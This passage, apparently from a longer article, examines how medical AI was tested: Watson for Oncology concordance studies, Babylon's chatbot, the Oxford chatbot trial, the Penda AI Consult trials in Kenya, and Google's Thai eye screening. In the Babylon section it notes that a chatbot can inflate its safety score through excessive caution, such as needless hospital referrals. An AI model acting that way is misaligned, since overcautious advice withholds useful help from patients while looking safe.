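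IBM described the training differently in public. Two months before STAT's report, John Kelly, a senior vice president, said that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data, including "historic patients and results".

### Counting how often Watson agreed

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology came from concordance studies, which count how often Watson's recommendations match the choices of the hospital's own doctors, usually a team of specialists who discuss each case. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, found nine studies suitable for pooling, with 2,463 patients in all.

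The results varied widely. The Indian, Thai and first Chinese figures below come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, which summarises earlier studies. The Shanghai figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, and the Danish figure comes from Scientific American.

| Place | Patients | Agreement with the doctors |
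|---|---|---|
| India | breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer | 81% (colon) to 96.4% (lung) |
| Thailand | 590 cases of nine cancers | 81% for past cases, 80% for new ones |
| China | breast and lung cancer | 79% (breast), 96.9% (lung) |
| Shanghai | 250 with colorectal cancer | 91%, but 72% for stage II rectal cancer |
| Copenhagen | an unpublished hospital study | about 33% |

The overall Thai agreement rates look steady, but the rates for individual cancers differed widely between past and new patients. Agreement rose from 56% for past patients to 78% for new ones on cervical cancer, and fell from 94% to 76% on rectal cancer. Small groups probably explain much of this. Some whole studies were also small, and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reviewed only 65 Korean patients with stomach cancer. With that few patients, chance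 alone could put the measured rate ten points above or below a true rate of 80%.

The scoring rule matters even more. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers commonly counted a match if the doctors' choice fell into either of the first two groups. A longer list of options makes a match easier. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that one version of another program, the Lung Cancer Assistant, matched the treatment on record in 27% of cases when only exact matches counted and in 76% when partial matches counted too.

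The people who ran the studies often had an interest in the result. As of September 2017, every study except one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. The Danish hospital, which found the lowest agreement, decided not to buy the system and did not publish its study.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients and Watson agrees with them on 90, a concordance of 90%. With that same concordance, Watson could be right about as few as 70 patients, if the doctors were right in all ten disagreements, or as many as 90, if Watson was right in all ten.

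High agreement also limits how much Watson can help patients, because advice that matches the doctors' choice doesn't change the treatment. When STAT's reporters visited Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, Watson suggested a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient. One of them found the articles attached to the recommendation helpful but said he had learned nothing new from Watson. Vincent The, who worked with IBM to introduce Watson in the Netherlands, said his company wanted to know whether it would "challenge us in our thinking".

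The best argument for concordance is that a system that matches expert advice could save doctors time. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India said that his 20-doctor panel could discuss only one case in six, and that Watson matched its advice for the vast majority of patients within seconds. If so, Watson would be valuable for the other five. To show this, the studies would have to include patients like those five, but hospitals tend to save panel discussions for unusual cases.

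A Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at a hospital in Thailand and whose company owned most of the Mongolian one. The high rate meant only that nobody there had the expertise to challenge them. Those patients may have gained more from Watson than anyone else, since the alternative was a generalist with little cancer training, but they were also the least protected if the advice was wrong.

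Agreement varied between countries largely because Watson reproduced the habits of one New York hospital. Taiwan follows American guidelines, so Watson's advice fitted there, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses. A Thai hospital used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment that Watson recommended most often, and in China, cost was the main reason for disagreement. The Danish doctors thought that Watson gave too much weight to American studies. Low agreement could therefore mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that a drug was too expensive.

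A hospital could also raise its figure by adding its own guidelines to the system. The Thai doctors who did this saw little point in having Watson repeat guidelines they had just added.

### The slides of 2017

In 2018, STAT described slides that Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented to colleagues in June and July 2017. The slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

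Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this recommendation arose during IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. The documents did not mention any harm to patients, and testing is meant to find such errors. STAT did not report how many cases IBM had tried, so the error rate is unknown. The error is worrying mainly because it is so elementary that a pharmacist with a list of warnings would have caught it.

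Norden also wrote that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Customers also complained. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM, "We bought it for marketing", and said the hospital could not use it for most cases.

IBM replied that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in a year, including national guidelines, and that 230 hospitals were using it. HealthExec reports that IBM also called STAT's account out of date. Both replies are reasonable, but a list of updates does not show that the errors had stopped. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the treating doctor always makes the final decision, but this protects a patient in New York much better than one in a hospital without an oncologist.

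Watson Health also cut staff and scaled back a separate hospital business in 2018, according to Healthcare Dive. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Companies sell units for many reasons, so the sale is weak evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's medical advice. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports that cancer clinics still mostly use AI for narrow diagnostic tasks, such as finding growths during an endoscopy, rather than for full treatment decisions.

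### The test that IBM did not run

IBM said that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated Watson for Oncology before hospitals began using it. The same hospital had supplied the system's training answers, so the specialists' approval showed at most that the system had learned what its trainers intended. As of 2017, there was no independent study of whether it helped patients.

Norden publicly defended this by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. Parachutes don't need a trial because nearly everyone who falls from an aircraft dies without a parachute and survives with one. The difference between two reasonable cancer treatments is usually far smaller, and no doctor can see it by watching a few patients.

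A first test would have been fairly cheap. IBM could have frozen one version of the software and run it on several hundred consecutive patients at hospitals that had no part in the training. Independent oncologists would then have rated Watson's recommendation and the local doctors' choice for each patient as good, acceptable or dangerous, without knowing which was which. If they had found no dangerous recommendations from Watson among 300 patients, the rule of three would have put its rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. IBM could have compared this with the doctors' own rate. It would also have needed extra cases with known hazards, such as severe bleeding, which may be too rare to turn up in a sample of 300.

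Such a test would have revealed whether the advice was safe, but not whether patients did better with it. For that, IBM would have needed a randomised trial that compared care with and without Watson. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at 95% confidence, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who survive in the two groups. Suppose that half the patients normally survive two years, and that Watson's advice raises survival by 20 percentage points among those whose treatment it changes. In a hospital where it changes one treatment in ten, overall survival rises only from 50% to 52%, and the trial needs about 9,800 patients in each group. Where it changes half the treatments, survival rises to 60% and fewer than 400 in each group are enough. The place to run the trial was therefore a region with few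 cancer specialists, where IBM hoped to do the most good anyway. A trial that assigned whole hospitals instead of patients would need more people, because patients at one hospital tend to have similar results.

IBM could have repeated the blind comparison for each major release, and a trial could have counted severe side effects within months. A two-year trial could have fallen behind both cancer treatment and the software. Mark Kris, who led the training in New York, recalled that treatment for every patient with advanced lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation. The software had 11 releases a year, so a trial that long would have partly tested versions that no longer existed.

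Before the first sale, a bad test result would only have delayed the product. By June 2017, hospitals around the world were already paying for it, and Norden warned his colleagues that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business.

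## Medical chatbots: passing the examination and advising a patient

Watson for Oncology gave its advice to doctors, who could reject it. A chatbot that advises patients directly lacks this safeguard, because most patients can't tell good medical advice from bad. Babylon Health, a London company, offered such a chatbot in a phone app. According to MIT Technology Review in 2018, users of these apps reported their symptoms, and the program judged whether the case was urgent or needed only bed rest and ibuprofen, a process doctors call triage.

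### Babylon's examination

At a live-streamed event at the Royal College of Physicians in London in June 2018, Babylon announced that its chatbot had scored 81% on questions from the MRCGP, the final examination for trainee general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, in Britain. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the company compared this with an average pass mark of 72% over the previous five years. Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, called the results "a landmark", and the college's president, Andrew Goddard, told the audience that AI was "the future".

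The chatbot did not take the real examination. The examiners don't publish it, so Babylon made its own version by choosing from publicly available questions, according to MobiHealthNews' *Babylon's AI passes mockup of UK's GP exam, goes head-to-head with doctors*. This version covered only diagnosis. Because the questions were public, Babylon's engineers could have seen them while building the program. The 72% was a pass mark for trainees, so the chatbot's 81% suggests that it would have passed the diagnosis part, but does not show how a typical GP would have scored.

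Babylon also compared the chatbot with seven GPs. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), by researchers from Babylon and Imperial College London, describes the test. The chatbot and the doctors assessed the same cases, and an independent judge rated the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. On 100 sets of symptoms the chatbot's accuracy was 80%, and the doctors' scores ranged from 64% to 94%. The chatbot's triage advice was safe in 97% of cases, compared with 93% for the doctors.

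In a press release carried by Scientific Computing World as *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*, Babylon described the chatbot's health advice as "on-par with practising clinicians". That is fair for these 100 cases, but with so few, chance alone could have moved the score by eight points either way. A chatbot can also score well on safety by being too cautious. One that sent every patient to hospital would never give unsafe advice, but it would be useless. Babylon's researchers acknowledged a "minimal reduction in appropriateness" compared with the doctors, so excessive caution may account for part of the chatbot's safety score.

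In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet* in November 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong objected that doctors had entered the symptoms, although Babylon had built the program for patients. They also thought that one weak doctor had distorted the comparison. This happens easily in a group of seven. If six doctors average 82% and the seventh scores 64%, the group's average drops to 79%, just below the chatbot's 80%. The critics saw no convincing evidence that the chatbot would beat doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse.

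By then Babylon was expanding. The company told Undark, for *Medical Advice From a Bot*, that people in Europe, Canada, Southeast Asia and Saudi Arabia had used its symptom checker more than 1.7 million times. David Wong, one of the *Lancet* critics, warned that developers can launch and change such programs very quickly, although the programs' potential effects are huge. Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021 and collapsed in 2023, when it closed its American business and its British one went into administration, a form of insolvency. It also employed doctors who saw patients by video, and it had been losing money heavily, so its failure is little evidence of how accurate the chatbot was.

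### Nearly perfect scores

Medical chatbots now mostly run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write a reply to almost any question. Researchers often test them on MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. People need about 60% to pass. Google's Med-PaLM scored about 67% in late 2022, its successor 86.5% in 2023, and Google's Med-Gemini 91% in 2024. By 2026 models had nearly perfect scores on licensing examinations, so researchers could no longer use those scores to tell which model was better.

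Developers have therefore turned to harder tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built HealthBench, which grades a model's replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that its models' scores doubled between GPT-4o, released in 2024, and o3, released in 2025. HealthBench is closer to a consultation than a multiple-choice question is, but it does not involve patients who are ill and have to act on the replies.

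Examination questions also leave out much of a doctor's work, because whoever writes them knows the answer and includes the facts that lead to it. If the patient has a sudden, violent headache, the writer will mention that it was sudden. A real patient may say only that his head hurts and ask whether it could be stress, not knowing that a headache that peaks within seconds can mean bleeding around the brain. A doctor would ask how quickly the pain came on, which a candidate in a written examination never has to do.

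### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study, measured how much this matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They had registered the design and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

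Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who develops a very severe headache at the cinema. All three had to agree on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. People in three groups used a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

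They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
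| Participant chose the right action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, those odds imply a success rate of about 47% in the control group. The choice of action matters more to a sick person, and there the researchers found no significant difference between people with a chatbot and people without one. Across all four groups, 43% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

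On their website, Bean and colleagues summarise the study by saying that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. Their results support this for naming a condition but not for deciding what to do, where the chatbots made no measurable difference.

### Where the conversations broke down

The first two rows of the table show that the models did about 26 percentage points worse in conversation than alone. Most of this drop probably came from information that participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked narrow questions, such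 as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied further details. In two others, a model focused its answer on a minor term in the message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended to a participant in Britain a partial American telephone number and then the Australian emergency line.

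An even larger share was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants put one in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and 34% of their suggestions were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, as only 39% of the conditions they listed were right. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

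In the most dangerous case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. A model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who had tried the chatbot once and got the first reply would have thought it safe. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 emergency conversations without a miss to show that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. Ordinary people would have to write the messages in their own words.

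Participants in all four groups also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were. Those who had used a chatbot did not rate the scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did, although developers might be expected to make chatbots cautious, since a needless trip to hospital would harm their reputation less than a death.

### Whether cheaper tests would have caught it

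Trials with people are slow, so developers would like to predict the results from an examination or a simulation. Bean and colleagues tested both methods. For the examination, they picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios and compared each model's scores with the results of the people who had used it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across the scenarios, the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

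In the simulation, a second language model played the patient. These artificial patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than the real participants did, and the scenarios that were hard for them were not especially hard for people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten artificial patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one, so ten conversations gave little more information than one. Perhaps the artificial patients described their symptoms as clearly as the scenarios did.

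The participants in the experiment were not ill, and the £2.25 they were paid may not have made them try very hard. Someone with a frightening headache would probably type more and read the answer more carefully, though fear can also make people think less clearly. The participants had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't have, and many still left out important facts. The control group worked under the same conditions, so these weaknesses affect the absolute percentages more than the comparison between groups.

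A more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would do better. Better medical knowledge alone would not help much with naming conditions, because the old models already got 95% right when given all the facts. A newer model would have to ask better questions and present its conclusion so clearly that people adopt it. Newer models may well do this, since developers train them on conversations, but a MedQA score does not measure it. Better knowledge could help more with choosing the right action, which the old models alone got right only 56% of the time.

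Repeating the study with a current model would be cheap and quick. Payments to the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, and collecting the data took less than eight weeks. A developer could repeat it before each major release, using the same scenarios and a new control group.

### A second reader in Nairobi

Language models may be more useful in medicine when a trained person talks to the patient. At Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. AI Consult, a program built on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means the program found no problems, and yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to open. Red interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge the warning but can still overrule it.

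In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow signal from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have missed it. One case cannot show how often the tool catches a mistake or raises a false alarm.

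*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the program to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, it ran silently in the background so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given. Doctors who did not know about the program then judged the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

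After a first month of getting used to the program, the officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the researchers' figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the program and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Both improvements are substantial, but the doctors still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with AI. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, which makes the exact percentages less certain but should affect both groups alike.

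Notes are an imperfect record of care, though. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were over a fifth longer than their colleagues'. An officer who listens to a child's chest but doesn't record it appears careless in the notes, and a program that reminds her to record it will make her appear better without changing what she does. This effect seems most likely in history-taking and examination, where errors fell the most, by 32%. It is a less plausible explanation for the fall in wrong diagnoses.

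Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. More than 60% of patients never answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which sells the underlying model and has an obvious interest in the result, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who judged the notes. However, the random allocation and blind judging make the result harder to dismiss.

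### How the officers used the warnings

OpenAI concluded from the Penda study that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The first month in the clinics partly supports this. When the program went live, it slowed down as more officers used it at once, and many received its replies too late. Testing before the launch had not revealed the problem. That month, officers with the program also left almost as many red warnings unresolved as their colleagues, who could not see them, and the fall in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance.

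Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached the officers, appointed someone in each clinic to promote the software, and told every officer how their handling of red warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red warning then fell to 20%, against 40% among officers without the software. The researchers measured the effect of the software and this effort together, so a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller benefit.

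The study also recorded two deaths that a warning might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain. The program silently raised several red warnings, but the officer did not have access to it. The other was a baby with a low oxygen level. The program generated a message recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether anyone saw it. About 40% of all visits without the program ended with an unresolved red warning, so a red warning before a death is weak evidence that AI Consult could have prevented it.

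### The randomised trial

A second group of researchers, including some from Penda, then ran a trial designed to measure what happened to patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on 9,691 patients who visited 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts determined which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

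Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the program multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a considerable benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

The program looked slightly worse in the raw numbers and better after adjustment. The researchers had assigned officers rather than patients to the two groups, and the officers in each group were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the program and 90 saw one with it, while at Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw totals mix the effect of the program with the effect of the clinic, much as Tesla's figures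 mixed the effects of software and roads. The adjustment is reasonable, and the estimate favoured the program in 14 of the 16 clinics. Still, WEMU reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", and few listeners would guess from this that treatment had failed for more patients in the AI group.

Doctors who reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits again preferred those from officers with the program, whose diagnoses and treatment plans were more often appropriate. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, which is a reason to keep the officer in charge. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and partly followed it in 573, and the reviewers thought the decision to follow or ignore it was justified in only 28% of cases. As in Oxford, good advice often had little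 effect on the people who received it, even though the officers had medical training.

AI Consult cost four cents per patient. Officers who used it prescribed antibiotics that cost about 15 cents less per patient, so it may have saved more than it cost, not counting staff and maintenance. Penda already had audits and regular feedback, so the program had less to improve there than it would in a poorly run clinic. It might help more in a public clinic without good electronic records, or it might not work there at all.

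A much larger trial would be needed to detect a benefit to patients. Under the formula given for Watson's missing trial, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.54% takes about 26,000 patients, 13,000 in each group, even if every patient's result is independent. Assigning officers instead of patients to the groups raises the number further. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

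Rare harm is just as hard to detect. The trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the program. By the rule of three, the absence of such harm among the 4,693 patients in the AI group rules out only rates above about one in 1,560. Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year, so if it used the program for all of them, a rate just below that limit would mean some 250 people seriously harmed each year. Nothing suggests the true rate is anywhere near this high, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

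Agweyu and colleagues decided against extending the trial because of the cost and effort. At their rate of enrollment, reaching 139,000 patients would have taken more than three years, and newer models would have replaced GPT-4o long before then.

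## Eye screening: laboratory accuracy and the clinics of Thailand

A program that looks for diabetic eye disease has a much narrower job than a medical chatbot, which has to get patients to describe their problems before it can give good advice. The program receives a photograph and returns one of a few answers, so researchers can measure its accuracy quite precisely. By 2016, Google had a program that scored almost perfectly on stored photographs. Researchers then studied its use in clinics in Thailand, where nurses had to take the photographs themselves.

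### Why retinal photographs suit machine learning

In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so that they leak or become blocked. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, it affects about 30% of people with diabetes and remains a leading cause of preventable blindness among adults of working age. Patients often notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best, so health authorities recommend regular eye checks for everyone with diabetes, but there are too few specialists to do them all. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 22,500.

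A nurse can photograph the retina through the pupil with a special camera. Signs of the disease appear in the photograph as tiny bulges in the vessel walls, spots of blood and fatty deposits, which specialists grade on a standard scale. Developers can therefore collect many thousands of expert-graded photographs to train a program. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* calls this grading a task "most suitable for the use of AI".

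### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly reports as negative.

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes come for screening, and 100 of them have retinopathy that a specialist should see. The program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Program reports disease | Program reports none | Total |
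|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The program misses 10 people who are ill and raises 45 false alarms. Of the 135 people it flags, 90 are ill, so two in three positive results are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same program would find 18 of them and raise 49 false alarms, and only about one in four positive results would be correct. A test with high sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the disease is rare.

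The program gives each photograph a score and reports disease when the score is above a threshold that the developers choose. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Uber's cars had a similar trade-off between missed dangers and needless braking.

### Google's result of 2016

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google published their program in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. They had trained it on 128,175 photographs, according to the review *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*. They tested it on two other collections, which *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* lists as EyePACS-1 (9,963 photographs of 4,997 patients) and Messidor-2 (1,748 photographs of 874 patients). *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* reports that the right answer for each photograph was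 the majority view of at least seven American eye specialists. The researchers tested the program at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to miss few cases | EyePACS-1 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Set to miss few cases | Messidor-2 | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Set to raise few false alarms | EyePACS-1 | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Set to raise few false alarms | Messidor-2 | 87.0% | 98.5% |

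The "area under the curve" summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Google's program scored 0.991 on one set and 0.990 on the other.

Both sets consisted of existing photographs, so the test left out much of the work of screening. A later test had the same limitation. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared the program with the human graders of the Thai national screening programme on 25,326 stored photographs. The program had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, against 74% and 98% for the graders. This was a serious test on patients from the country where Google meant to use the program, but it included only "gradable" photographs,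 meaning those clear enough to judge. Nobody had yet counted how often a nurse in a busy clinic would take an ungradable one.

### Eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying the program. Emma Beede, a Google researcher, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the visits took place over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai.

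Before Google's program arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and that answers took another week or two. MIT Technology Review reported a total wait of up to ten weeks, whereas the program could in principle answer within ten minutes. Doctors dismissed some nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and these nurses also hoped the program would back them up.

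The program sped up screening when it worked. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in unsuitable light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. In a bright room the pupil narrows and lets less of the camera's light reach the retina. The clinics also had to upload each photograph, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

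At first, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing it.

### How a rejected photograph leads to a wrong referral

The rejections did not make the program less accurate on the photographs it accepted. The harm came from what happened to patients whose photographs it rejected. If a nurse took a photograph in a bright room and part of it was dark, the program gave no result because the quality was below its limit. The clinic, following its rule, then referred the patient to a specialist. The patient might make the trip for nothing, or stay at home with an undetected eye disease.

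Suppose the program rejects the photographs of 21% of the 1,000 imaginary patients, and that people with and without the disease are equally likely to have a bad photograph.

| | No photographs rejected | 21% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the program finds it | 90 | 71 |
| Ill, and the program clears them | 10 | 8 |
| Healthy, and the program flags them | 45 | 36 |
| Ill, with a rejected photograph | 0 | 21 |
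| Healthy, with a rejected photograph | 0 | 189 |
| Sensitivity on accepted photographs | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity on accepted photographs | 95% | 95% |

If all 210 people with rejected photographs travel to a specialist, the number of healthy people who make the trip rises from 45 to 225. If none of them travels, 29 ill people go without a diagnosis instead of 10. The true result lies between these extremes, because many patients don't follow up a referral. In a trial in Rwanda, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, only 51.5% went to their appointment when they heard the result at once, and 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. People told only that their photograph was unclear have less reason to go than people told that it shows disease.

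Accepting every photograph would not solve the problem. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested a different program, RetinaLyze, in ten Danish general practices. It rejected none of the photographs, although human checkers judged 18.6% of them too poor to grade. The program found the disease in 14 of 19 affected eyes, a sensitivity of 74%. Leaving out the bad photographs raised this to 80%, though with so few affected eyes the difference could be chance. Staff would have told patients that the other five eyes were free of the disease. Google's strict limit on quality had protected people from that kind of error, but it led to extra journeys.

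Google changed the procedure in response to what the researchers saw. Eye specialists reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records and decided whether the patient needed to travel. This spared some patients a trip, but it returned part of the work to the specialists the program was supposed to relieve.

### The prospective study in Thailand

The observers had worked alongside a larger study of the program's performance. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists then determined the correct result.

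For sight-threatening retinopathy, the program had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The specificities were nearly the same, at 95.4% and 95.5%. The program had frustrated nurses in some clinics, but it was at least as accurate as the specialists who would otherwise have read the photographs. Although Google helped fund the study, the comparison with regional specialists is more informative than any of the earlier ones, because the photographs were taken in ordinary clinics as patients arrived.

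The study also confirmed the problem with photographs. Retinal Physician reports that the program rejected between 8% and 39% of images, a range so wide that conditions must have mattered a great deal. In all, 31.5% of patients received a referral for retinopathy, poor eyesight or a photograph that the program could not grade.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the accuracy figures but considered the practical benefits "implied but unproven". Nobody had measured whether quick results made patients more likely to attend their appointments or freed up specialists' time. They added that referring more patients is of little use in a country without enough specialists to treat them.

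### The trial behind IDx-DR

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. In 2017 the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with a known history of retinopathy, at ten American primary-care practices.

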